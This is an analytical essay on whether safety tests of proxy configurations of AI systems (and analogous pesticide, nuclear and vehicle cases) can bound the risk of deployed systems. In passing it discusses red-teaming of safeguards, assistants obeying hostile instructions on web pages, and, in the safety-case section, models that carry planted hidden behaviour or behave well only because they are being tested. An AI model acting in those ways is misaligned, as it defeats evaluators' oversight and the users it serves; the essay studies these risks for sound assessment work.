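# When evaluations on proxy configurations can bound the risk of a deployed system

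## What is a proxy configuration, and what does it mean to bound a risk with one?

In safety assessment, a proxy configuration is the version of a system that assessors test in place of the version people will use. An AI company may test an earlier snapshot of its model, or the final model with fewer tools than customers will give it. Pesticide regulators calculate how much of a chemical reaches the water beside a standard field, and toxicologists dose one species to learn about related species. A proxy result may support a bound, which is a claim that the risk in use is no higher than a stated value, with a stated confidence. It may instead support only an estimate, a best guess that could be too high or too low, or no conclusion about the risk at all.

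Real decisions depend on which of these it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, notes that companies and governments rely partly on tests of dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to release a model, and that the validity of such tests can be difficult to judge.

### What belongs to a configuration

A configuration is everything that determines how a system behaves in use: its version, safeguards, instructions, tools, computing budget, users and surroundings. The deployment configuration is the one people use. Any of these components can differ between the test and the deployment. Much the same categories apply to software and to a chemical used on a field.

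| Component | In an AI system | In an environmental assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Version | model snapshot, later fine-tuning | active substance and the product that contains it |
| Safeguards | refusal training, input and output filters, human approval | unsprayed strips beside water, low-drift nozzles |
| Instructions | system prompt (standing text the model receives before any user writes) | label rules on dose and timing |
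| Tools | web access, code execution, memory, scaffold | type of sprayer |
| Budget | computing time, session length | amount per hectare, number of treatments |
| Users | experts, novices, attackers | growers, and how closely they follow the label |
| Surroundings | connected accounts and live services | soil, slope, weather, size of the stream, species present |

AI companies already use "configuration" this way. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of a single new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A test result for "the model" would be ambiguous unless readers knew which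 configuration was tested.

The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges the same ambiguity. The Code was released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that one model may exist in many versions with different tools and safeguards. For risk assessment, it counts several of these versions together, among them the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Its list of risk sources also includes factors outside the software: the level of human oversight, the number of users, the motives of attackers and the fragility of the environment the model might affect.

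Testing a model is different from testing a system. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it, with document retrieval, filters, tools and sometimes other AI agents. The same weakness in a model can have different effects depending on the system around it. If a model tends to make things up, it may invent a historical fact when used on its own, invent a refund policy as a customer-service chatbot, or pay out the wrong refund as an agent with access to the payment system. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and stored memory in the test.

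A model's safety score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that supplies it with prompts, tools and memory (some evaluators call this a harness). *HarnessSafe* (2026) measures how well AI agents contain harmful content that gets into lasting parts of the scaffold, such as reusable skills. The model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in one coding scaffold, Claude Code, and 62.3 in another, Codex CLI. Testers can't avoid this problem by checking each component separately. *RADE* (2026) gives the example of a router, which sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model. The router may predict quite accurately which model people prefer on average and still send the most dangerous requests to the cheap one.

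### Why assessors test a stand-in

Testing the deployed system itself would avoid the many differences between test and deployment, but often nobody can do it. For example, a regulator cannot poison a river to find out what a pesticide does there. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) lists tests that could seriously harm testers or the public, operating conditions that are extremely hard to arrange, and costs out of proportion to a very unlikely scenario.

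Time is another reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that teams often run these tests under intense time pressure, on commercial schedules. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If a company keeps training its model until shortly before release, most of its results will come from earlier snapshots that customers never use.

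Sometimes the deployed system does not exist yet when the model is tested, because the developer sells access to other firms that add their own instructions and tools months later. Under the Code, developers should match the test configuration to the expected context of use, including integrations they plan or know of for similar models. That is sensible, but it makes the test configuration a forecast. A new pesticide is in the same position before approval, since no farm has used it and there are no measurements of it in streams.

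Testers also choose some proxies to make the test harsher. For example, they may remove a model's safeguards to imitate an attacker who has bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues want testers to evaluate the model both with and without safeguards, and to report which version produced each result. If the deployed version was not tested, their standard gives full credit only to a report that estimates the difference in capability between the tested and deployed versions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, includes a similar question about results from versions other than the released model.

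### Estimates, bounds and margins

Suppose a company has built a coding assistant, an AI model with software that lets it write and run code. Testers give it short sessions without web access, and it fails in 0.5% of tasks. The company will deploy it in long sessions with web access and can tolerate failure in 2% of tasks. Can the company conclude from the tests that the deployed assistant will fail in less than 2% of tasks?

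"About 0.5%, perhaps somewhat more" would be an estimate. "No more than 2%, with 95% confidence" would be a bound. If D stands for the deployment configuration and P for the proxy, the bound has this form:

R(D) ≤ R(P) + margin

R is the risk, measured here as the share of tasks that fail. It depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of situations that arise in use and how often each occurs. The same assistant has a different R when it is used for small bug fixes than when it is used to rebuild a payment system.

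R(D) is the quantity the company cares about and cannot observe before release.

R(P) is the failure rate in the proxy configuration, and the measured 0.5% may differ from it. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in AI 800-3 between accuracy on one fixed set of test questions and accuracy over the larger population of similar questions. A bound has to cover the larger population, because users will not bring the assistant the test questions. It also has to be based on enough tests. One failure in 200 tasks and five in 1,000 both give 0.5%, but a system with a true failure rate of 2% would show one failure or none in 200 tasks about 9% of the time, and five or fewer in 1,000 less than 0.01% of the time. A bound is therefore stated with a confidence level, and careful assessors use an upper confidence limit instead of the raw 0.5%.

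R(P) depends on more than the model, even with a very large sample. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The margin is the extra allowance for differences between proxy and deployment. The true gap is R(D) − R(P), and the bound holds exactly when that gap is no larger than the margin. In the example, the margin and any sampling uncertainty can together total at most 1.5 percentage points, which would let the failure rate quadruple. The company has to set the margin from evidence about the gap, and then check whether the sum stays under 2%. Setting it at 1.5 points because that is what the tolerance leaves would assume the conclusion that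 the company is trying to establish.

Evidence of that sort is scarce. The Code of Practice requires a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, tests that failed to draw out all the model could do, and safeguards that users circumvent. It gives no number and requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk. McCaslin and colleagues concede that no well-established method exists for estimating how far a tested version differs from a deployed one, and accept even a brief qualitative description. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact snapshot, scaffold and run. A few points matter little to a score near 80%. Rates close to zero usually vary less than that in absolute terms, but a variation of two points would use up the coding assistant's whole allowance.

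### Why the error need only be one-sided

A proxy gives a good estimate of a deployed system's risk when the two have similar risk. To give a bound, it only needs to be true that the deployed system's risk exceeds the proxy's by no more than the margin, even if the deployed system turns out to be much safer.

Suppose testers pick only very hard tasks, and an assistant fails 30% of them but only 0.1% of tasks in ordinary use. As a prediction, the test result was 300 times too high, yet the claim "no more than 30%" was true without any added safety margin. Now suppose a rival product fails 1.9% of the time in testing and 2.1% in use. The test predicted its failure rate almost perfectly, but the product exceeds a 2% limit that it met in testing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that traditional evaluation results may not correlate well with behaviour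 in deployment. A poor correlation would make those results unreliable as estimates, but it would not show whether they overstated or understated the risk.

A conservative proxy is a configuration that assessors choose because its measured risk should be at least as high as the deployment's. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. For that kind of request, the API without a system prompt is therefore a conservative proxy for the website. Using the website's results to estimate the risk of the API without a system prompt would understate that risk.

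A test designed to be harsher than deployment may not be. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes tests of disallowed content that it ran without system-level safeguards and built around cases its existing models were handling poorly. It states that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. Both choices probably push the measured rate above the rate in use. But the cases were hard for earlier models, and a new model may have weaknesses that those models didn't. Removing safeguards can also make a test understate capability. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, so the scores without safeguards were not an upper limit on capability. They suggest that the training that removes refusals may also degrade performance.

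Some accounts of evaluation set a stricter standard than a bound needs. Kaur holds that an inference from test to deployment requires test inputs that represent the deployment distribution, a large enough sample, and robustness that extends beyond the particular test items. The Code's definition of external validity similarly refers to evaluations "suitably calibrated" to serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. An estimate should meet these standards, but a bound can rest on unrepresentative inputs if somebody can show that they are harsher than those in deployment. Showing that may take as much knowledge of the deployment as constructing a representative sample would.

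The assistant that failed 30% of the very hard tasks was safe in use, but no company with a 2% tolerance could have cleared it on that evidence. A proxy has to be hard enough that its failure rate bounds the deployed system's, but not so hard that a safe system can't pass.

### From a failure rate to a risk

The discussion so far has treated the failure rate as the risk. An evaluation measures what a system can do or how often it misbehaves. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so estimating it from evaluation results takes a further step. One measure in the Code of Practice covers model evaluations, and a separate one requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

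Even a score with "harm" in its name may not measure real-world risk. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calculates expected harm by multiplying the share of harmful queries that a model complies with by the average severity of the resulting answers. The result is in rubric points per query, and *FUSE* states that it is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm. To convert it into one, an assessor would need to know how many people make such queries, how many of them would act on the answers, and what would stop them.

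The scale of a deployment can change its risk even if the failure rate stays the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google framework according to which small or private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a coding assistant fails five times a day if it handles 1,000 tasks a day, and 5,000 times if it handles a million.

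The severity of a failure can change as well. In the company's short test sessions, a failure was a broken program on a machine with no web connection. In a long session with web access, the same mistake might send a customer's password to a stranger, or go unnoticed for hours while the assistant builds on it. The 2% tolerance makes sense only if the company set it with those failures in mind. Even then, the 0.5% failure rate from the short sessions is not enough by itself to determine whether the rate will rise by more than 1.5 percentage points when sessions are long and the assistant can reach the web.

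## Which arguments carry a result from the proxy to the deployed system?

The company with the coding assistant measured a failure rate of 0.5% in short sessions without web access, and it wants to claim a rate of at most 2% in long sessions with web access. Four kinds of argument could support this claim, but each has premises that the 0.5% result cannot establish. The company can argue that the two configurations do not differ in any way that matters (equivalence), or that the tested one is worse in every way that matters (dominance). It can also argue that the deployed configuration lies between ones it has tested (bracketing), or that it knows from earlier releases how much failure rates in testing and in use tend to differ (measured discrepancy).

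### Equivalence

If nothing that affects the risk differs between proxy and deployment, then R(D) = R(P), and the margin only has to cover sampling error. The argument fails if there is even one such difference, including one nobody has noticed.

The equivalence argument fails for the coding assistant because session length and web access both matter. It might still hold for a smaller change, such as new colours in the program's window.

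Philosophers of science call this problem extrapolation, and Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is a standard treatment. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on the book, Trott explains the crudest approach, which Steel calls simple induction. Researchers using it assume that a result carries over unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. Perversely, the less they know about the proxy and the target, the fewer differences they can name, and the more freely this approach lets them extrapolate.

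*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how often various conditions occur, how strongly each condition acts, and which causal pathways exist at all. All three apply to the coding assistant. Customers may bring more long tasks than the testers did. An extra hour of work may raise the failure rate more when the assistant is browsing. Web access also adds a new pathway, because the assistant can follow hostile instructions on a web page. The company could reweight its test results to match the operational profile, but that corrects only for how often conditions occur. Reweighting can't reveal how often the assistant obeys a hostile page, because no offline task contains one.

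### A robot vacuum as a stand-in for a car

Laplante and colleagues propose a five-phase process for finding a harmless stand-in for a critical AI system. Assessors rate the system's risk, identify candidate proxies, check that they are similar to it, write "misuse cases" (descriptions of what could go wrong) and run those cases on the proxies. In their example, the aim is to test how an autonomous vehicle's navigation system avoids obstacles. The proxies are a robot vacuum, a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower, in rising order of criticality.

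To check similarity, assessors compare the machines' physical environment, purpose, operating characteristics, algorithms and development techniques. In the worked example, the vehicle, the weed killer and the vacuum all operate on land, use the same algorithm and run on Java. They differ only in the social consequences of failure, which score 9 out of 9 for the vehicle and 0 for the other two. Even the vacuum scores 9 (catastrophic) for risk to humans, the same as the vehicle. The template has no entry for speed, weight or stopping distance, so two machines can match almost perfectly and still have very different accidents.

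Laplante and colleagues call the template a starting point that they expect each industry to refine, and they say a proxy is unlikely to cover the critical system completely. Their similarity check includes running ordinary use cases on both the proxies and the vehicle. This provides evidence about situations that are safe to test on the vehicle, but assessors want the proxy for situations that are unsafe to test on it.

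This kind of proxy is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the vacuum hits chair legs because of a bug in code it shares with the car, engineers should look for the same bug in the car. But if the vacuum never hits anything, they have learned little about whether the car will stop for a child.

### The extrapolator's circle

To claim that a proxy is equivalent to the deployed system, assessors have to know which factors determine the risk in deployment and that the proxy matches on those factors. Steel calls the problem this creates the extrapolator's circle. As Khosrowi puts it, checking the proxy may take so much knowledge of the target (here, the deployed system) that one could get the answer from the target alone, which would make the proxy redundant.

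Steel proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism step by step in the proxy and then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Late stages are especially informative because, if the whole effect has to pass through one of them, any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, mould toxins that cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Testing them on humans would have been unethical. People exposed to aflatoxins did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the toxin. According to a passage that Trott quotes from Steel, the first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but the second phase made the toxin harmless very effectively in mice and not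 in rats or humans. Human cells in the laboratory also showed a type of mutation seen in exposed rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better proxy without tracing the whole process in humans. Khosrowi cites Julian Reiss as doubting that they escaped the circle.

Khosrowi's own objection is that people had already been exposed to aflatoxins. The researchers were explaining cancers that had occurred, whereas policy-makers usually want to predict the effect of something they have not yet done. He gives the example of free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics from a region where nobody has received a net cannot show what people there will do with one. A safety evaluation before release is also this kind of prediction. Such predictions can succeed. Russo (2009),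 in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, recounts how economists tested auction designs in the laboratory before the US government sold broadcasting licences in 1994, and the chosen design worked as expected.

AI developers can also go beyond statistics on past behaviour by running parts of the deployment in advance. Khosrowi similarly suggests testing the bed nets' insecticide on mosquitoes from the region before handing out any nets. The coding company could put hostile instructions on its own web pages and see whether the finished assistant obeys them.

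The company could also look for a late stage that all harm has to pass through. The assistant can delete a file or send a password only by issuing a command, and its scaffold carries out every command. If the scaffold reliably blocks dangerous commands, longer sessions and stranger inputs matter much less. But the assistant also writes code that customers later run on their own machines, and those commands don't pass through the scaffold. Steel's shortcut works only if there is no other route to the harm, and the company has to understand its deployment quite well to rule one out.

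Even where the shortcut works, it does not produce a bound, because it does not give the size of the effect. As Russo explains, Steel's theorem allows researchers to infer that a cause operating in the proxy also operates in the target, provided that the mechanisms in the proxy do not have opposing effects. Trott adds that the toxin left fewer traces on the DNA of rats than on that of human cells, so the effect in rats might be a lower limit for the effect in humans. A lower limit on harm gives a regulator a reason to ban a substance, but approving one requires an upper limit.

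### The European rule for similar models

Appendix 2 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, as published in July 2025, sets out when a developer may rely on one model's assessment for another. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one systemic risk at a time (a large-scale risk such as help with biological weapons), if it meets three conditions:

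- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

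The developer also has to add a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

A developer that meets the conditions does not need independent external evaluators for that risk before release, and does not have to give them free access to the model afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer does not have to update that report every six months either.

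The "safer" half of the rule is a dominance argument that lower scores mean less capability and less capability means less risk. This is plausible for misuse but doubtful for accidents. The Code lists poor reliability as a possible source of risk, and a weaker coding assistant may well break more things. Capability benchmarks would not show this, so the developer would have to catch it under the third condition.

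A more serious objection is that the exemption for a new model could rest on an old reference model that nobody examined properly. Normally, a reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, must have received the report. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared satisfies this requirement without any assessment.

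The Code contains safeguards against this. The developer must know the old model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. It must also give the AI Office a justification for the comparison. If the old model loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. The benchmark condition also prevents a developer from using an old model to exempt a much more capable new one.

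These safeguards limit the damage, but they do not replace the missing assessment. A developer that never looked for dangers in its old model will have little reason to believe it has any, which is the problem with simple induction. Time on the market provides some evidence, mainly about harms that people would notice and trace to the model.

Small differences can also add up. Appendix 2 does not require outsiders to have evaluated the reference model, so an exempted model could apparently serve as the reference for its successor. Appendix 2 also does not limit how many times this can happen. If five successive models each score one point higher than the one before, and the developer treats each one-point difference as negligible, the fifth scores five points higher than the original.

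For changes to a single model, the Code allows developers to keep any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. They must update the assessment when they have reasonable grounds to think that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, and new integrations into other software. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before customers get the new version. Giving web access to a model assessed offline could therefore require an update.

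### Dominance

A dominance argument can carry a result from a proxy to a deployment even when the two are dissimilar. Suppose the risk depends on a list of factors, such as session length and the number of hostile web pages, with each factor scaled so that higher is worse. The argument has three premises: the list is complete, the proxy is at least as bad as the deployment on every factor, and the risk never falls when a factor gets worse. Changing the proxy into the deployment one factor at a time then never raises the risk. The deployment's risk R(D) is therefore no greater than the proxy's risk R(P), and the company needs no margin beyond sampling error.

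Dominance also loosens the extrapolator's circle. The company has to know which direction each factor pushes the risk, but not how far.

The company's existing tests can't support this argument, because they are milder than the deployment in both session length and web access. The argument would need new tests, with longer sessions than any customer gets and plenty of hostile web pages. Even then, the premise that risk never falls when a factor gets worse may be false. Web access raises risk by exposing the assistant to hostile text, but lowers it by letting the assistant look up documentation and avoid mistakes.

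Russo describes a distinction in Steel's book between a factor that raises an effect compared with its absence and one that raises the effect further with each increase. For example, a system with access to a few outdated sites could be riskier than one with no web access, but also riskier than one with full access. A test with full access would then understate the risk for customers whose firewalls block most of the web.

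*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed dominance argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse by novices below a threshold. A red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The red team is more skilled than novice attackers, has at least the same resources and earns a lot of money if it succeeds, which should make the test harsher than real use.

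The safety case also claims that the tested safeguards are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, with account bans evaluated separately. The only difference is that the developer repairs known holes every 24 hours in deployment, while in the test it also repairs them after every three successful requests. Holes therefore close sooner in the test, which could make the safeguards look stronger than they are in deployment. Whether the proxy is conservative depends entirely on an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. If the experts are right, a real attacker also faces a repair after every three useful requests or sooner, so the test is no easier on the safeguards than deployment is. If they are wrong, an attacker might put thirty requests through one hole before the daily repair, while the red team lost the same hole after three.

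The safety case also claims that the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. Clymer and colleagues argue that the inputs change little, so behaviour could differ dramatically in only three ways. The model might be misaligned only in rare situations, someone might have planted hidden behaviour in its training data, or it might behave well only because it is being tested. They consider each of these implausible for this threat. One of their reasons for doubting the third is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement applied to the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for every new model. A better red team would not solve this problem, because a model that behaves differently under test can make the results of even a harsh test look reassuring.

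The resulting bound extends only one month ahead. The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk approaches the threshold. In a simulation where a method of bypassing all the safeguards suddenly appeared, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure is only illustrative.

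### Models without safeguards as an upper limit

Developers can also test a model with its safeguards removed and treat the result as the worst case. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, safeguards affect an attacker only by costing time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (p_post) or without them (p_pre). The attacker needs answers to r requests and makes Q requests a day, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers at three a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the chance of success after 60 days with safeguards equals the chance after 20 days without them. E(r) can't be negative, so safeguards never help the attacker in this model, and p_pre is always an upper limit on p_post.

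A model can score higher with safeguards than without them, as sometimes happened in the OpenAI model card that McCaslin and colleagues cite. The safety case would miss such a result because it scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unrestricted version's answer, and a released model's answer could not score higher even if it were better.

The higher of the two versions' scores is therefore a safer limit than the unrestricted score alone. Under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators should get access to both the most capable released version and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, which would let them make this comparison after release.

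Testers also have to bring out the best performance that either version is capable of, which is called elicitation. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires developers to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and to match the tools and scaffolds of expected use. Testers who elicit as well as the strongest relevant attacker have the basis for a dominance argument. Those who only reproduce the expected tools can argue only for equivalence, and a customer with a better scaffold could get more out of the model than the testers did.

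### From a dangerous ability to a test task

The tasks in a test are also stand-ins, for the harmful acts that nobody wants to carry out. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an argument that a model is unable to provide dangerous help with cyberattacks, even without safeguards. They break it into steps:

1. Choose a risk model, meaning an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the AI system helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
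2. Choose proxy tasks. They use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string by breaking into a practice system.
3. Set a threshold. The system must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Choose an evaluation setup, such as an automated agent working alone or a person working with the model.
5. Run the tests, and show that the evaluators got the most out of the model.

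Moving from real attacks to exercises is a substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. For each substitution, the template adds a side-claim that the replacement is good enough. This side-claim needs its own evidence, from experts or from experiments with people of known skill.

Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the real ability. Correlation may be enough for an estimate, but their definition of an adequate task also requires that failure on it imply that the threat is of no concern. That holds if every system capable of the real attack could also pass the test. The conservative choice for an inability argument is therefore an easy task, although for the coding assistant's failure rate it was a hard one. A model that can't solve exercises easier than the real attack probably can't carry out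 the attack, but failure on harder exercises doesn't support that conclusion. Goemans and colleagues apply the same logic to risk models in their template, where they tell developers to start with those that demand the least sophisticated abilities.

Goemans and colleagues list several ways this argument can fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. Adding up scores on separate skills may miss what a model can do by combining them. A state attacker may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators do. To account for weaknesses in elicitation, they recommend setting the threshold conservatively, which amounts to adding a safety margin.

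They also note that the template treats each claim as simply true or false. In practice, a developer is less than certain of each claim, and its confidence in the whole argument falls with each claim added. If it is 90% confident in each of the choice of tasks, the threshold and the elicitation, its confidence that all three are right could be as low as 70%.

The argument no longer works once a model passes the tests. Clymer and colleagues start with such a model, one that could give real help to attackers, so their safety case has to rely on safeguards.

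### Bracketing

Bracketing uses at least two proxies. If the deployment lies between them, and the risk has no peak in the middle, then the deployment's risk is no higher than the worse of the two results:

R(D) ≤ max(R(P₁), R(P₂))

Testing both extremes of a factor is useful when the company doesn't know whether that factor raises or lowers the risk. For example, it might test the assistant in ten-minute and eight-hour sessions. If all customer sessions fall within that range, the company only needs to know that no intermediate length is riskier than both extremes.

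The argument fails if risk peaks somewhere between the two tested configurations. For example, if the assistant is most dangerous with access to a few outdated websites, tests with no web access and with full web access will both miss the problem. A third test in between would help, though it could still miss a narrow peak.

Results are harder to carry over when several factors change at once. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.5% of tasks in short offline sessions, 0.8% in long offline sessions and 0.9% in short sessions with web access. The deployment combines long sessions with web access, so it is not between the tested configurations, even though the company has tested each feature separately. Adding the two increases to the original rate gives 1.2%, but the factors may reinforce each other. A hostile instruction that the assistant reads in the first minute could affect eight hours of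 work, and the true rate might be 3%. The company therefore has to test the combination. If each of the seven components of a configuration had two settings, there would be 128 combinations.

The aflatoxin case shows how easily researchers can misjudge where the target lies relative to the proxies. Aflatoxin gave rats cancer but not mice. Human cells carried more of the toxin's traces on their DNA than the rats did, which puts humans beyond the rat, not between the two species as one might have guessed. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish and the rats were alive, so the method may explain part of the difference. The proxies of Laplante and colleagues don't bracket their target either, because the vacuum, the weed killer and the lawn mower are all less critical than the car.

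### Measured discrepancy

A company with a record of earlier releases can measure the gap between test and use without knowing what causes it. For each release, it subtracts the failure rate in testing from the failure rate among customers. It then chooses a safety margin large enough to cover the gaps it has seen. The Code of Practice says that a safety margin should take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which includes this kind of evidence. The monitoring it requires after release can supply the failure rate among customers.

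Suppose the coding company has released four earlier versions, with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points. Adding the largest gap to the new test result gives 1.4%, which is below 2%. But even if the new version is just like the earlier ones, there is a one in five chance that its gap will be larger than all of theirs. The company would need nineteen earlier releases to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

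The weak point is the premise that the new version is like the earlier ones. If the earlier assistants had no web access, their gaps came from other causes, such as messier code or vaguer customer instructions, so a record of those gaps is not evidence about hostile web pages.

The record may also be too favourable. The company released only versions that had done well in its tests, so it never learned how versions that did poorly would have behaved in use. It also can count only the failures someone noticed. If a customer's password leaked and nobody found out, that failure is missing from the customer side of the comparison, and the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

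## What can statistics guarantee when test conditions differ from use?

A company without a long record of earlier releases can still use its test results to bound the risk if the tests match the conditions of use. If the conditions differ in a known way, the company can calculate how much looser the bound becomes. If they differ in an unknown way, it needs further assumptions, some of which it may be unable to check before release.

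### When tests match use

Engineers use the standard calculation for systems that act only on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. If test results are independent, the system passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure. This supports the claim that p is below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence. A system with p at exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that many tests with probability

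(1 − 0.001)^4,602 ≈ 0.01

and a worse system would pass them less often. So either p is below 1 in 1,000, or the system had the kind of luck that an unacceptable system has at most 1% of the time. (Strictly, the probability drops below 1% only at test 4,603. The figure of 4,602 is exact if the assessor starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, which has the same effect as one extra test.)

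For other targets, the assessor solves (1 − p)^N = α, where α is one minus the confidence level. When p is small, the solution is close to p = ln(1/α)/N. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, which gives the "rule of three", a bound of about 3/N after N tests without failure. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

By this calculation, 149 tasks without failure would be enough to claim a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The coding assistant failed some tests, so the company needs a version of the calculation that allows for failures. One failure in 200 tasks gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2.35%, which is over the tolerance. Five failures in 1,000 tasks give a limit of about 1.05%. Both limits apply only to the short offline sessions the company tested.

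The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement that certain flight-control systems have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour. Showing this with 99% confidence by testing alone would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years.

### The assumptions behind the calculation

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, attaches to this calculation:

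- The mix of test cases is the same as the mix of demands in use.
- Test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- The testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- None of them fails.

Nuclear engineers can come close to meeting these conditions. A reactor's protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Failures are also easy to spot, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the protection software to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands. The original requirement was 1 in 10,000, which would have taken about 46,000 tests without a failure to support at 99% confidence. Bishop and colleagues recount that the experts could not agree that the evidence supported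 the stricter figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system.

The coding company would find the conditions harder to meet. If its graders miss half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Independence is also doubtful if the assistant keeps a memory between tasks, because one mistake may cause several more.

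Failures that come in runs can make a clean record much less informative. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model with two parameters: the failure probability p, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without failure is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

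Suppose a system's average chance of failing a test, p, is 1 in 1,000. If results are independent, its chance of failing right after another failure, λ, is also 1 in 1,000, and it passes all 4,602 tests about 1% of the time. If λ is 90% and p is unchanged, it passes them all about 63% of the time, because its failures are bunched together and most test campaigns miss them.

More testing does not always solve this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who doubts that test results are independent may eventually lose confidence in the system as failure-free results accumulate. In some cases, a record with a few failures gives more confidence than a record with none. Isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long runs, whereas a failure-free record fits both a reliable system and one whose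 results are strongly correlated.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose that every task belongs to exactly one class, such as small bug fixes or database changes. For each class, let t be its share of the tests, o its share of actual use, and q the probability that the system fails on a task of that class. The failure rates in the proxy and deployment configurations are

R(P) = sum of t × q over all classes

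R(D) = sum of o × q over all classes

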